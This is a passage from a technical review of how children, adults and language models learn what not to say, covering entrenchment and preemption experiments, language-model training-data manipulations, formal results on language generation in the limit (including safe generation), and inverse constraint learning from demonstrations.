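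If entrenchment is right, the more common verb should sound worse in an unusual sentence whether or not people agree on an alternative way to say it. It sounded worse only when they agreed on one. "Disappeared the rabbit" sounded worse than "vanished the rabbit", but "swim children to shore" sounded as good as "backstroke children to shore". A second experiment, in which every unusual sentence described someone causing something to move, gave the same result. This is good evidence against the simplest form of entrenchment, although the experiments may have been unable to detect a small effect of frequency.

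Studies that tried to predict people's judgments from word counts reached conflicting conclusions. In two papers from 2012, Ambridge and colleagues found that preemption explained nothing beyond what entrenchment explained. In 2014, with a larger corpus, they found the reverse. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* then reported a study from 2015 of people aged 5 to 6, 9 to 10 and 18 to 22. It found support for entrenchment in the two older groups, but no support for preemption in any group. The two counts are so closely correlated that a small change in the data can determine which one appears to matter.

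Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalysed data from five earlier papers. They measured how strongly each verb was associated with a pattern, given how common both were, instead of using raw counts. Used alone, either the preemption or the entrenchment measure almost always predicted people's judgments of errors such as "She poured the cup with water", but the researchers could rarely separate the two effects.

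Ambridge and colleagues had more success separating the two effects with the prefix "un-". English speakers say "untie" but not "unsqueeze". Under entrenchment, they avoid "unsqueeze" because they have often heard "squeeze". Under preemption, they avoid it because they have often heard other verbs for what it would mean, such as "release". These are different words, so neither frequency count includes the other. Ambridge and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies, added a new one with adults, and found separate effects of entrenchment and preemption. A meta-analysis across the studies confirmed both effects and suggested that preemption becomes stronger with age.

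The age at which these effects begin is less clear. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2014) found that children already use both kinds of evidence about "un-" at age four. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* reported some effect of both in children aged nine or ten, but not in younger children. Even at that age, entrenchment affected only borderline words that people occasionally use, such as "unbandage".

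*The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* tested sentences like "Someone laughed the man" in English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and K'iche', a Mayan language, with adults and with children aged 5 to 6 and 9 to 10. Using more languages did not separate entrenchment from preemption, because the counts used to measure them were again too closely related. Meaning also affected judgments in most of the languages. People were more willing to accept "someone broke the truck" than "someone laughed the man" partly because they could more easily see the cause and its result as a single event.

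### Languages invented for the purpose

Researchers who invent a language can decide exactly how often each verb appears and what it means. Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught people six invented verbs and two constructions with different meanings. One verb always appeared in the same construction, even where its meaning called for the other. Learners then became much more cautious about using any of the six verbs in new ways. With verbs they had never heard, however, they still took the meanings of the constructions into account.

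To separate the accounts completely, Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, taught 80 adults a language in which each sentence was a verb followed by "gos" or "kem". They heard:

- "chila gos" 64 times
- "tombat kem" 64 times
- "coomo gos" and "coomo kem" 32 times each

All learners heard these 192 sentences, but the particle "kem" had a different meaning in each condition. In the preemption condition, both "gos" and "kem" meant that someone was acting on an object, as in "he bounced the ball". In the entrenchment condition, "gos" kept this meaning, but "kem" meant that the object moved by itself, as in "the ball bounced".

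Learners then rated sentences they had not heard, including "chila kem" and "panjol kem", where "panjol" was a new verb. In the preemption condition, "chila gos" had always taken the place of "chila kem", so both accounts predict that "chila kem" should sound worse than "panjol kem". In the entrenchment condition, "chila gos" meant something different from "chila kem", so only entrenchment predicts a difference.

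Learners rated "chila kem" lower in the preemption condition but not in the entrenchment condition. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, supported both results. In the preemption condition, the data were about 139 times more probable if there was an effect than if there was none. In the entrenchment condition, they were about 11 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

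The result makes sense if learners consider whether they ever had a chance to hear the missing sentence. Learners in the entrenchment condition never saw a scene in which "chila kem" would have been right, while those in the preemption condition saw 64 such scenes and heard "chila gos" every time.

For children, the researchers replaced the verbs with animal names, because it is hard to teach children invented verb patterns. Their preregistered plan, *General notes on update*, uses "squeako" for a mouse. In the entrenchment condition, "squeako kem" would mean one mouse and "squeako gos" several mice. They had abandoned an earlier version after preliminary data suggested that extra changes to the language had weakened the test.

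Samara and colleagues (2025), in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, reported five studies with adults and children. Preemption had an effect in all five. Entrenchment had no detectable effect in any, and three provided positive evidence that it had none. They concluded that a successful model of how people learn restrictions on generalization must make forms compete only when they have the same or similar meanings.

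The studies strongly support this conclusion for people learning a small language over a short time. They do not rule out an effect of entrenchment in English, where a speaker hears a common verb thousands of times over many years rather than 64 times in an experiment. The separate effect of words like "squeeze" on "unsqueeze" still needs an explanation. Ambridge and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that both effects might arise from a learner's attempts to express meanings, without either being a separate mechanism.

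The experiments also do not explain how a child identifies rivals, a question that Perfors and colleagues left open too. "Gos" and "kem" had exactly the same meaning in the preemption condition, but two English patterns rarely mean exactly the same thing. With language models, researchers can remove the rivals from all of the training text. These tests have so far given less support to preemption for individual verbs.

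Karina Tachihara and Adele Goldberg studied a natural language, Spanish, instead. Adults learning a language usually rate acceptable sentences much as fluent speakers do, but are more tolerant of unacceptable ones. In *Learning Unacceptability* (2025), the researchers gave undergraduates in Spanish classes three days of exposure to conventional sentences, without feedback. Afterwards, the students were better at recognising unconventional sentences as unacceptable. An earlier account, *Language learners' unacceptability judgments improve with repeated exposure to acceptable sentences*, gives the number of students as 61.

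The students had learned to reject unacceptable sentences by seeing only acceptable ones. Preemption predicts this, but any sentence that preempts an error also counts towards entrenchment, so the result does not distinguish between the two accounts. The effect was strongest in intermediate learners, as Tachihara and Goldberg had predicted. A beginner may not know enough Spanish to expect one form and notice that the speaker has used another.

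## Do language models learn what not to say? 2023 to 2026

Tachihara and Goldberg could choose the Spanish sentences their students read for three days, but they could not control what Spanish the students already knew. A researcher who trains a language model from scratch chooses every sentence in its training data. This allows an experiment that nobody can do with a child: delete one kind of sentence, train a second model on the rest, and compare the probabilities the two models assign to an error.

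A language model computes a probability for each word that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model to make the word that actually follows more likely. Nobody marks any sentence as ungrammatical, so the model receives only positive examples, apart from mistakes in the training text. Chatbots are also trained on people's ratings, so researchers who study this question mostly use models without this extra training.

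### Unlikely or ungrammatical?

The probabilities for the next word add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. Training therefore pushes down everything that doesn't appear, whether English forbids it or nobody happened to write it. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, contrast "One hour was lasted by the meeting" with "The editor was defenestrated by the writer". Most people have probably never heard either verb in the passive, but they reject only the first sentence. So a low probability for "was lasted" isn't enough to show that a model has learned a prohibition. The model must also treat "was lasted" differently from passives that are merely rare.

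Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why nobody can read grammaticality directly from a sentence's probability. People express some messages far more often than others. If errors are rare, then roughly

P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(message)

P(the same sentence with one error) ≈ P(message) × ε/K,

where ε is the chance of making an error and K is the number of different errors a speaker could make. With ε at 1/100 and K at 10, the correct version of any message is about 1,000 times as probable as a given incorrect one. But if one message is 10,000 times as common as another, an incorrect version of the common message is still ten times as probable as the correct version of the rare one. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people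 seldom write about several moons.

Researchers therefore compare pairs of sentences with nearly the same message, so that the message's probability cancels out. In tests by Hu and colleagues, two models gave the grammatical sentence in a matched pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, the best of five scoring methods ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, so no cut-off separates the two groups cleanly.

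A model might still represent the difference internally. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, averaged the list of numbers that a model computes by the end of a sentence, once over grammatical sentences and once over ungrammatical ones. They then classified new sentences by their position along the line between the two averages. To check that this line did not simply track probability, they refitted it using improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the line tracked probability, it should then have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

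This is the best evidence that models distinguish forbidden sentences from ones that are merely rare, although the method worked on only 13% of the tests for the smallest model, compared with 94% for the largest. The tests cover grammar in general, including subject-verb agreement. A model could do well on them and still have trouble with exceptions specific to a single verb, which are harder for children too.

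### "Five days was lasted by the vacation"

Most English verbs that take an object can be used in the passive, but "last" and "cost" sound odd in it. Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, asked 84 people to rate active and passive sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between the two ratings, which they called the passive drop, averaged 59 points for verbs of duration, such as "last" and "take". It was only 8 points for verbs like "emit", even though linguists had listed them as exceptions.

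They then trained models with GPT-2's design on 100 million words of web text and calculated a passive drop from the models' probabilities. Across verbs, this drop correlated with the human one at 0.709. OpenAI's own GPT-2 models, trained on about 8 billion words, matched people less well, with correlations between 0.385 and 0.659. In the 2024 paper, which used somewhat different scoring and statistics, the correlation for models trained on the smaller text was about 0.9. A much simpler model that uses only the previous two words reached 0.68.

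These correlations provide little evidence about rare verbs like "defenestrate". Leong and Linzen acknowledge that the ordinary verbs in their test, such as "hit" and "drop", are common enough that the models' training data probably included many passive uses of them. On 475 verbs that Ambridge and colleagues tested in 2016, the correlation was only 0.42, though the human ratings for those verbs were also less consistent.

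Entrenchment is one explanation for how the models learned the exceptions. In the 100 million words, Leong and Linzen found 5,666 active uses of "last" and four passive ones. But the ratio of active to passive uses correlated at only 0.212 with the models' passive drop. That count included sentences like "it won't last", which have no object and cannot be made passive. The later paper counted only active sentences with an object, of which "last" had 723. The logarithm of the resulting ratio correlated at 0.62 with the human passive drop. The models predicted people's judgments better than this ratio did, so they must have used something else as well.

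To find out what causes the passive drop, Leong and Linzen edited the training text and trained new models on it. They cut the verb "drop" from 3,279 active uses with an object and 1,146 passive uses to 3,253 and 18, which gave it the same ratio of active to passive uses as "last". They did the same for all twelve pairings of four ordinary verbs with three exceptional ones. The edited verb's passive drop rose every time, but it reached the exceptional verb's in only one pairing, partly because the exceptional verb's own passive drop had unexpectedly fallen. Frequency therefore explains some, but not most, of the resistance to the passive.

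Deleting passives is also an odd test of entrenchment, because it removes positive evidence for "was dropped" without adding evidence against it. A further experiment avoids this problem by inserting an invented verb into up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became. This resembles entrenchment, but the verb's passive sentences also became more likely than before, and the drop grew only because the scores for its active sentences rose faster.

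Meaning might account for what frequency leaves unexplained. Pinker proposed that the passive suits verbs that describe doing something to the object, such as "drop" but not "last". The researchers replaced ordinary verbs in active sentences with "last", "cost" and "resemble", producing sentences such as one about a pilot who "lasted" a bomb into the water. This weakened the restriction on using "cost" and "resemble" in the passive but had no consistent effect on "last". Most uses of "last" have no object, so the edits affected at most 9% of its occurrences.

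Leong and Linzen predicted that the invented verb's passive drop would be smaller when the verb replaced ones like "murdered" than when it replaced ones like "bordered", but the drop was slightly larger. They count this result as support for a role of meaning, although it contradicts their prediction. The evidence for that role therefore comes mainly from two verbs.

### Verbs with and without a rival

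In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to separate preemption from entrenchment, which Leong and Linzen had not tried to do. They used 14 existing models and 120 combinations of a verb and a construction. Eighty of the combinations had dative verbs like "donate", 20 had verbs like "laugh" and "melt", and 20 had verbs like "pour" and "spray".

One study measured how surprising a sentence is in bits per word, where one extra bit means half the probability. For each verb, it subtracted the score of the usual form ("donated the books to the library") from that of the unusual one ("donated the library the books"). In LLaMA-2 7B, a mid-sized model, this gap was 3.12 bits for "donate" and 0.21 for "give". Across the 80 dative verbs, the gap had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgments.

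People gave their judgments by choosing between the two patterns. Someone can prefer one pattern without rejecting the other, so the 0.79 is better evidence of preferences than of prohibitions. The model also scored merely uncommon forms of some rare verbs much like forbidden ones. People were almost equally happy with both patterns for "cable" and "telegraph", but the model's gaps were 1.82 and 1.74 bits. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the formal or old-fashioned texts in which the verbs appear.

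To separate preemption from entrenchment, one study compared 20 verbs that have a clear rival form with 20 that do not, matched for overall frequency. In LLaMA-2 7B, the average gap in log probability between the usual and unusual sentences was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a rival and 0.91 for the others. In an eight-word sentence, this would make the unusual version about 480,000 times less probable than the usual one for verbs with a rival, and about 155 times less probable for the others. If only a verb's total frequency mattered, the gaps should have been similar.

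The comparison counts against that simple form of entrenchment, but it is weaker evidence for preemption than it appears. A verb was classed as having a rival if one construction made up at least 60% of its relevant uses, and could be classed as having none if no construction exceeded 45%. A model that had only learned how often each verb occurs in each construction would also show a larger gap for verbs with one dominant construction, even if the rival forms did not suppress the errors.

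Guo and colleagues also evidently cite the wrong paper for this design. They attribute it, together with ratings of 24 verbs, to "Winkler et al. (2015)", which is listed in their references as a paper about attention and judgments of frequency and duration. Elsewhere they call the ratings "Robenalt & Goldberg". Robenalt and Goldberg did use this design, comparing errors that have an agreed alternative with errors that lack one, but their first experiment used 14 pairs of verbs, which does not obviously match the 24 verbs. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 with these ratings, which deserves less weight until someone has checked where the ratings came from.

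The last experiment gave the smallest GPT-2 model extra training on ten dative verbs. The table shows how much the gap between the double object and prepositional patterns changed, averaged over five runs.

| Extra training | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Three times as many prepositional uses | +0.73 |
| Both patterns equally common | −0.43 |
| Three times as many double object uses | −0.29 |
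| Balanced sentences with ten other verbs | +0.03 |

Adding prepositional uses widened the gap more than adding double object uses narrowed it. Guo and colleagues argue that preemption predicts this asymmetry, because an established form suppresses its competitor. They concede that the model's original training data already contained far more of the usual forms, which could produce the same result.

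### Taking the rival away

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues tested preemption by removing the rival form from the training data of some small models. The data came from 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, with each word reduced to its dictionary form so that "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as "laugh". For each of six verbs, they trained some models without sentences that used the rival form, such as "she made me laugh". They trained others with those sentences but removed the same number of other uses of the verb, such as "he laughed", so that the verb was equally common in both sets of training data.

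If "she made me laugh" preempts "she laughed me", the models trained without the first form should assign the second a higher probability than models trained with it. For most of the verbs, they assigned it a lower probability, so training on the first form seemed to make the error more likely.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because many verbs allow both patterns. A model that reads "Mom boiled the water" and "Mom made the water boil" can learn that a verb used in one pattern can also be used in the other. When it then reads "made me laugh", it treats "laugh" a little more like "boil". The models may have learned that the two forms are similar without learning that one excludes the other.

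They also looked for evidence during training. Right after a model processed a batch of text containing a sentence like "she made me laugh", its scores for that pattern and for the error tended to move in the same direction, whereas preemption predicts opposite directions. But each batch contained about 8,000 words, nearly all unrelated to the verb, so this evidence is weaker than that from the removal experiment.

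Removing the rival form for every verb, 7,452 sentences in all, changed the result by making the errors slightly more likely, as preemption predicts. This might have been because the models could no longer learn from verbs like "boil" that the patterns go together. However, removing the rival form only for verbs that normally take no object, and leaving it for verbs like "boil", had a similar effect on most of the six verbs. The models may therefore learn a weak prohibition from many verbs at once, so that seeing "made her giggle" lowers the chance of "laughed me".

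Neither result is secure for every verb. When the researchers repeated the experiment without reducing words to their dictionary forms, removing the rival form for only "sneeze" or only "smile" made the error with that verb more likely instead of less. These verbs have the fewest sentences of the rival type. The experiment also covers only one kind of error and one small model design. Wang and colleagues mention work by Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim on dative verbs that did find some preemption in models, though how much depended on how the sentences presented the gift and the recipient.

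### Which number should change?

The two 2026 papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Guo and colleagues measured the gap between the error and the rival form, then trained a model on more examples of the rival. Suppose the error starts at 6 bits per word and the rival at 5. If the extra training lowers them to 5.5 and 4, the gap grows from 1 bit to 1.5, which looks like preemption even though the error has become more likely.

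Wang and colleagues raise this objection and show that it matters in practice. When they applied the gap measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" seemed to show preemption, even though keeping the rival form had made errors with these verbs more likely. They also object that Guo and colleagues gave extra training to a model that had already learned to avoid the errors, so their experiment can't show how the model first learned to avoid them.

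The gap is the right measure for comparing different sentences in one model because it removes the effect of the message. Wang and colleagues compare the same sentence in two models, so the message is already constant and they can look at the error alone. Leong and Linzen's passive drop is also a gap, and the objection applies directly to their invented verb, whose passive became more likely even as its passive drop grew.

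A wider gap in probability between a correct sentence and an error still affects what a learner says. A speaker choosing between "she made me laugh" and "she laughed me" will make the error less often as the gap widens, even if both sentences become more probable. But people also judge "she laughed me" to be wrong when they read it, and the gap cannot explain why.

Together, the papers show that a model's choice between two forms follows their relative frequency in its training text, and that for dative verbs this choice is fairly close to people's. They do not show that a verb's use in a rival form makes an error with that verb less acceptable. The most direct test found that it made the error more acceptable, at least in small models.

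### From models to children

The experiments with edited text use small models because researchers must train many of them, and each of Leong and Linzen's took two days. Small models are also closer to a child's situation. Leong and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child hears 26 to 91 million words by age 13. A model trained on about that much text ranked the acceptability of verbs in the passive much as adults do. This is good evidence that ordinary language contains enough information to learn many exceptions without corrections or an inborn list of verb classes. However, the text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and training could go through it up to 50 times.

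How the models learn may tell us little about how children do. A program that learns to predict the next word has to track frequencies, so it is unsurprising that frequency affects its judgments. Children also want to be understood, and they hear adults reformulate their mistakes. They can see actions affect people and objects, whereas a model has to infer what "affected" might mean from which words occur together.

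The models were trained on text without the scenes it described, and this matters most for preemption. A child who watches a clown make a girl laugh can see which other descriptions would have fitted. Samara and colleagues found preemption in learners who could tell from the meaning when two forms competed, so its absence in text-only models is weak evidence against it in children. Wang and colleagues suggest adding information about the scene to the training text, since some transcripts include notes on what was happening.

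They also propose testing whether people show the effect that appeared when they removed the rival form for all verbs. An experimenter could teach people a rival form for some invented verbs and then ask about others. Adults in Boyd and Goldberg's study had already extended a restriction this way with invented adjectives.

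## Producing valid examples without identifying the rule, 2024 to 2026

A language model can write good English without determining which grammar of English is correct, because it only has to produce sentences and can leave out whole constructions without making a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) keeps Gold's setting but changes the learner's task from identifying the target language to generating strings from it. After each example, the learner outputs one string that has not yet appeared, and it is never told whether that string was right. It *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target.

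They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning any collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list. Examples include the collection of all infinite regular languages and the collection of all infinite context-free languages. No single learner can identify every language in either collection from positive examples alone. The languages must be infinite because a learner would eventually run out of new strings to produce from a finite one.

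### An algorithm that retreats

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) illustrates the task with a collection of sets of whole numbers. The collection contains the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, and, for every whole number i, the set "i and up". No learner can identify every set in the collection, because any finite sample of the whole numbers also fits the set that starts at the smallest number seen.

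A learner that used the first listed language that fits the examples could get stuck on "all whole numbers", as in Gold's model, and keep producing numbers that are too small.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this. At step t, it considers the first t languages on the list and discards any that do not fit the examples. Of the rest, it keeps only those that lie inside every fitting language before them. The languages it keeps are therefore nested, and it outputs the first unseen string from the smallest. (The computable version compares only the beginnings of the languages, and lengthens these as needed.)

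In the table, the target is "1 and up", and the algorithm tries numbers in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on.

| Step | Example shown | Language added | Smallest language kept | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | all whole numbers | all whole numbers | 0 | no |
| 2 | 5 | 0 and up | 0 and up | 0 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 and up | 1 and up | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | −1 and up | 1 and up | 1 | yes |
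| 5 | 6 | 2 and up | 2 and up | 7 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | −2 and up | 1 and up | 7 | yes |

At step 5 the guess is too narrow, but the output is still valid, and the method works in general for the same reason. If a language earlier on the list lacks some string of the target, that string eventually appears and rules the language out. Once all such languages are gone, every language before the target that still fits the examples contains the target, so the algorithm keeps the target for good. Any language it keeps further down the list lies inside the target, so every output from then on is valid.

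Now suppose the target is all whole numbers and the text continues with 0, −1, −2 and so on. The guess becomes "0 and up", then "−1 and up", then "−2 and up", and never settles. Cautious Connie failed to identify N in the same way, but a learner that only has to produce valid numbers can keep changing its guess forever without producing an invalid one.

In this collection, the learner could also output a number larger than any it has seen, which is always in the closure of the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the closure is not always enough. Suppose each language consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, ..., plus any finite set of extra numbers. The examples so far might all be extras, so their closure contains nothing new. The learner can still take the two largest examples and continue with the same gap, producing 26 after 20 and 23. This always gives a valid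 number once the two largest examples are both larger than every extra, but the learner can't tell when that has happened.

### When do the mistakes stop?

The theorem doesn't limit how long a learner may take before all its outputs are valid. Suppose a company permits all but finitely many of an infinite list of kinds of payment. A learner can reach a point after which it produces only permitted kinds. But Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, point out that for any number of steps T, some policy that fits the examples forbids all of the learner's first T outputs.

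For a finite collection, by contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some fixed number of different examples is always enough for producing valid strings. No fixed number guarantees identification, even with two candidates. If the target is either all strings or the strings of even length, a learner could see a million even-length strings without knowing which it is. It can still produce valid strings by keeping to even lengths.

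Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Generation in the Limit* that the fixed number can be enormous. One of their examples has two languages over an alphabet of, say, ten numbered symbols. In one, every odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and every even-numbered symbol at least once. The other language reverses these rules. Both languages are infinite and regular, but they share only the 10! = 3,628,800 strings that use each symbol exactly once. If the text contains all of these and nothing else, any new string belongs to at most one of the languages, and the learner has to guess. With 20 symbols, the two languages share about 2.4 × 10^18 strings.

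For regular languages in general, the number can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the collection. Eight languages, each recognized by a small finite-state machine, can share a finite set of more than 2^256 strings, or about 10^77. For context-free languages, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number from the grammars, even when there are only two. Arenas and colleagues construct pairs of grammars that share exactly 2^t strings if a given program halts after t steps, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

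These numbers are for the worst possible text. In the ten-symbol example, a single string containing symbol 2 twice would resolve the ambiguity. The results rule out a useful guarantee that holds for every text, but they don't show that a learner will usually need so many examples.

Another option is to let the learner make mistakes forever, provided they become rarer. Panigrahi (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, proved that this makes more collections learnable, even if the share of wrong outputs must fall to zero. Li and colleagues describe such a collection. Its items come in blocks of one, two, three and so on, and the target leaves out at most one item from each block. As the learner uses up blocks, it has to move to new ones and may make another mistake in each, but the blocks keep getting longer, so the mistakes can become rare.

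### How much of the language can the learner produce?

When the target was all whole numbers, the algorithm's guess always left out infinitely many of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner that stops making mistakes must leave out part of the language in this way.

Kalavasis and colleagues define *exact breadth* as being able, from some point on, to produce every unseen string of the target language and nothing else. They show that a learner can achieve this for precisely those collections of languages that it could identify in the limit. If the learner can identify the target, it can produce all of it. Conversely, a range of outputs that exactly matches one language matches no other, so it identifies the target. *On the Limits of Language Generation* had already proved a version of this result for a large class of models, including those that predict the next word.

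The task is easier if the learner may miss finitely many strings. In the example of the company that forbids finitely many kinds of payment, the learner can limit its output after t examples to kinds numbered above t. Once t passes the last forbidden kind, every kind in this range is permitted, and the learner misses only finitely many permitted kinds. No learner can identify this collection, so the relaxation helps.

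It does not help with the "i and up" collection. Suppose the learner sees examples from "0 and up" until it gives up all negative numbers, then sees −1 and further examples until it gives up everything below −1, and so on. If this never ends, the target is all whole numbers, yet the learner has repeatedly given up infinitely many of them. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) proved that the learner fails on some collections of regular languages even if the strings it produced earlier count towards covering the target.

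In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) asked instead what share of the target a learner can produce. With the original algorithm, the share can fall to zero. For instance, when the target is all positive integers, the algorithm may switch to languages that contain only the examples so far and the multiples of 2, then of 4, then of 8. They found another algorithm that always produces at least a fixed positive share, and later showed that the best possible guarantee is one half. A learner cannot guarantee more even if it knows the target, because about half of the strings can appear in the text before the learner produces them.

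A learner could produce half of the target overall and still produce almost nothing from long stretches of it. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measured the share produced within every sufficiently large region. If the items lie along a single line, the best guaranteed share can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the collection of possible targets, but one learner achieves the best guarantee for every target at once. With two or more dimensions, such as the amount and date of a payment, doing as well as possible on one target may mean doing worse on another, so the designer has to decide which targets matter most.

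### What a few questions add

Charikar and Pabbaraju also considered learners that may ask whether a particular string belongs to the target. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a limited number of questions does not let a learner generate in the limit from any additional collections. A learner that cannot ask can assume that each answer is "no" until the string appears in the text, then change it to "yes" and redo its calculations. Because the number of questions is limited, it has to do this only finitely often.

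A learner with unlimited questions can ask about every string in turn. This gives it the same information as Gold's informant, so it can identify every countable collection.

A few questions can still save a lot of time. In Arenas and colleagues' example, asking about one string with a repeated symbol can replace more than 3.6 million examples. Bai and colleagues' result concerns only what is eventually possible. They also found collections for which a single wrong example in the text makes success impossible.

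### Avoiding a harmful language

In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (January 2026), Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos added a harmful language H that the learner must avoid while generating from a target language K. The learner sees strings from both languages, each labeled "target" or "harmful", and a string that belongs to both eventually appears with each label. The learner must eventually produce only new strings that are in K but not in H. If there are only finitely many such strings, or none, it must eventually stop producing strings.

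Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that, for some collections, no learner can always identify the safe part of K, even though the harmful examples resemble the negative evidence that Gold's learners lacked. In their proof, K is all the integers, and H at first contains only 0 and the positive even numbers. Each time the learner correctly names the safe part, the text adds another negative number to the harmful examples, first −1, then −2, and so on. If this never ends, only the positive odd numbers are safe, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

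The difficulty here is that the text never confirms that a number is safe. A number with the "target" label may get the "harmful" label later, so the learner has to work out H from examples of H alone, which is Gold's problem again. The paper instead attributes the result to the fact that the text need not show every negative example, since some strings may belong to neither K nor H. That can't be the reason in this case, because K contains every number, so the text eventually labels every unsafe number as harmful.

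Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue by reduction that no learner can generate safely from every collection of languages. If one could, it would stop producing output whenever the target language lay inside the harmful one, so testing pairs of languages would show which lie inside which. These results could be used to sort the languages that fit the examples, with smaller ones first. Always guessing the first language in that order would identify every language, which Gold had proved impossible.

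This argument has a gap. Always guessing the smallest language that fits the examples is the subset principle, which can fail even when the learner knows exactly which languages contain which others. If the target is all integers, the learner guesses "−1 and up", then "−2 and up", and so on forever. The proof requires the examples to eventually rule out every language smaller than the target, but when there are infinitely many of them, that may never happen.

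The conclusion still holds, because another proof in the paper constructs the text directly, much as Gold did. In a simple case, the target is all positive integers, and the harmful language is either all of them or the even numbers together with the odd numbers up to some limit. The text presents even numbers as harmful until the learner produces an odd number. It then labels that number and all smaller ones as harmful, and returns to even numbers until the learner produces a larger odd number, when the step repeats. If the learner eventually stops producing larger odd numbers, it fails because infinitely many odd numbers are still safe. If it keeps producing them, every number turns out to be harmful, and it fails because it should have stopped producing numbers altogether.

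In this case, the task is difficult only because the learner must output nothing when no safe string exists. If it may output anything in that situation, it can produce odd numbers larger than any known harmful one. Anastasopoulos and colleagues say that their reduction also covers this relaxed task, but the same gap affects it.

A different collection shows that the relaxed task can be impossible too. At stage n, the target is all integers from −n up, and the harmful numbers are 0, the positive even numbers and the positive odd numbers up to n. The learner sees −1 to −n as examples of the target, so the only new safe numbers are the odd ones above n. Once the learner produces one of these, a later stage begins. If the stages never end, the target is all integers and the harmful numbers are those from 0 up. Only negative numbers are then safe, but the learner has produced positive ones infinitely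 often. There are infinitely many safe numbers at every stage and in the limit, so the learner never had to fall silent.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also describe cases in which a learner can succeed:

- K and H share only finitely many strings. The learner can ignore the harmful labels and generate from K, because the text eventually shows every shared string and the learner never repeats what it has seen.
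- Every possible target has infinitely many strings outside every possible harmful language. The learner combines a narrow guess at K with a broad guess at H.
- Both languages come from identifiable collections, and the learner can find out whether any safe string exists.

The learner can make its broad guess at H with the method that failed for the target, which is to keep the first language on the list that fits. It ends up with H or a larger language, and overestimating H only makes the learner more cautious. The collection with stages does not meet this condition, because "−n and up" contains only n numbers that are not in "0 and up".

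The impossibility results show that for some collections no learner can succeed, but negative examples can still help. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proved that a learner given both positive and negative examples can achieve full breadth on every countable collection. In that setting, the labels are final, whereas in safe generation a string labeled "target" may still turn out to be harmful.

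## Inferring prohibitions from safe demonstrations, 2018 to 2026

A learner that receives strings from an unknown language has no information about why those strings appeared and others did not. A robot watching a person cross a room often has more information, including where the person is going. If people keep walking around an empty patch of floor when they could walk straight across it, they are probably not supposed to step there.

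The robot learns from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of actions that show acceptable behaviour. A *reward* is a number that measures how well an action serves the demonstrator's goal, such as minus one for each step on the way to a door. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. In the simplest case, a *constraint* is a set of actions that the demonstrator must avoid however much reward they would bring. *Inverse constraint learning* is the task of inferring the constraint from demonstrations that obey it, usually with the reward already known.

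### The long way round

Suppose that a walker can reach a door in 4 steps by crossing a certain cell of the floor, or in 6 steps by going around it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people choose a route with a probability proportional to e^(reward), so they usually take good routes and occasionally take worse ones. If these are the only two routes and the walker may use both, the probability of the long one is

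e^(−6) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12.

If the cell is forbidden, the long route is the only one left, so its probability is 1. One demonstration of the long route therefore favours a ban by about 8.4 to 1, and three independent demonstrations favour it by about 590 to 1.

The size principle also favours hypotheses that leave fewer alternatives, but here an alternative counts for more if it would have been more rewarding. If both routes took 6 steps, one demonstration would favour the ban by only 2 to 1. Preemption is a similar inference, since the speaker says "she made me laugh" instead of the shorter "she laughed me".

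All this assumes that the robot knows what the walker wants. Suppose the long route passes a window, and the walker values the view as much as saving ten steps. The long route is then worth 4 and the short one −4, so the walker takes the long route 99.97% of the time when both are allowed. Even 300 demonstrations of the long route would favour a ban over a love of the view by only about 1.1 to 1. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally assume a known reward.

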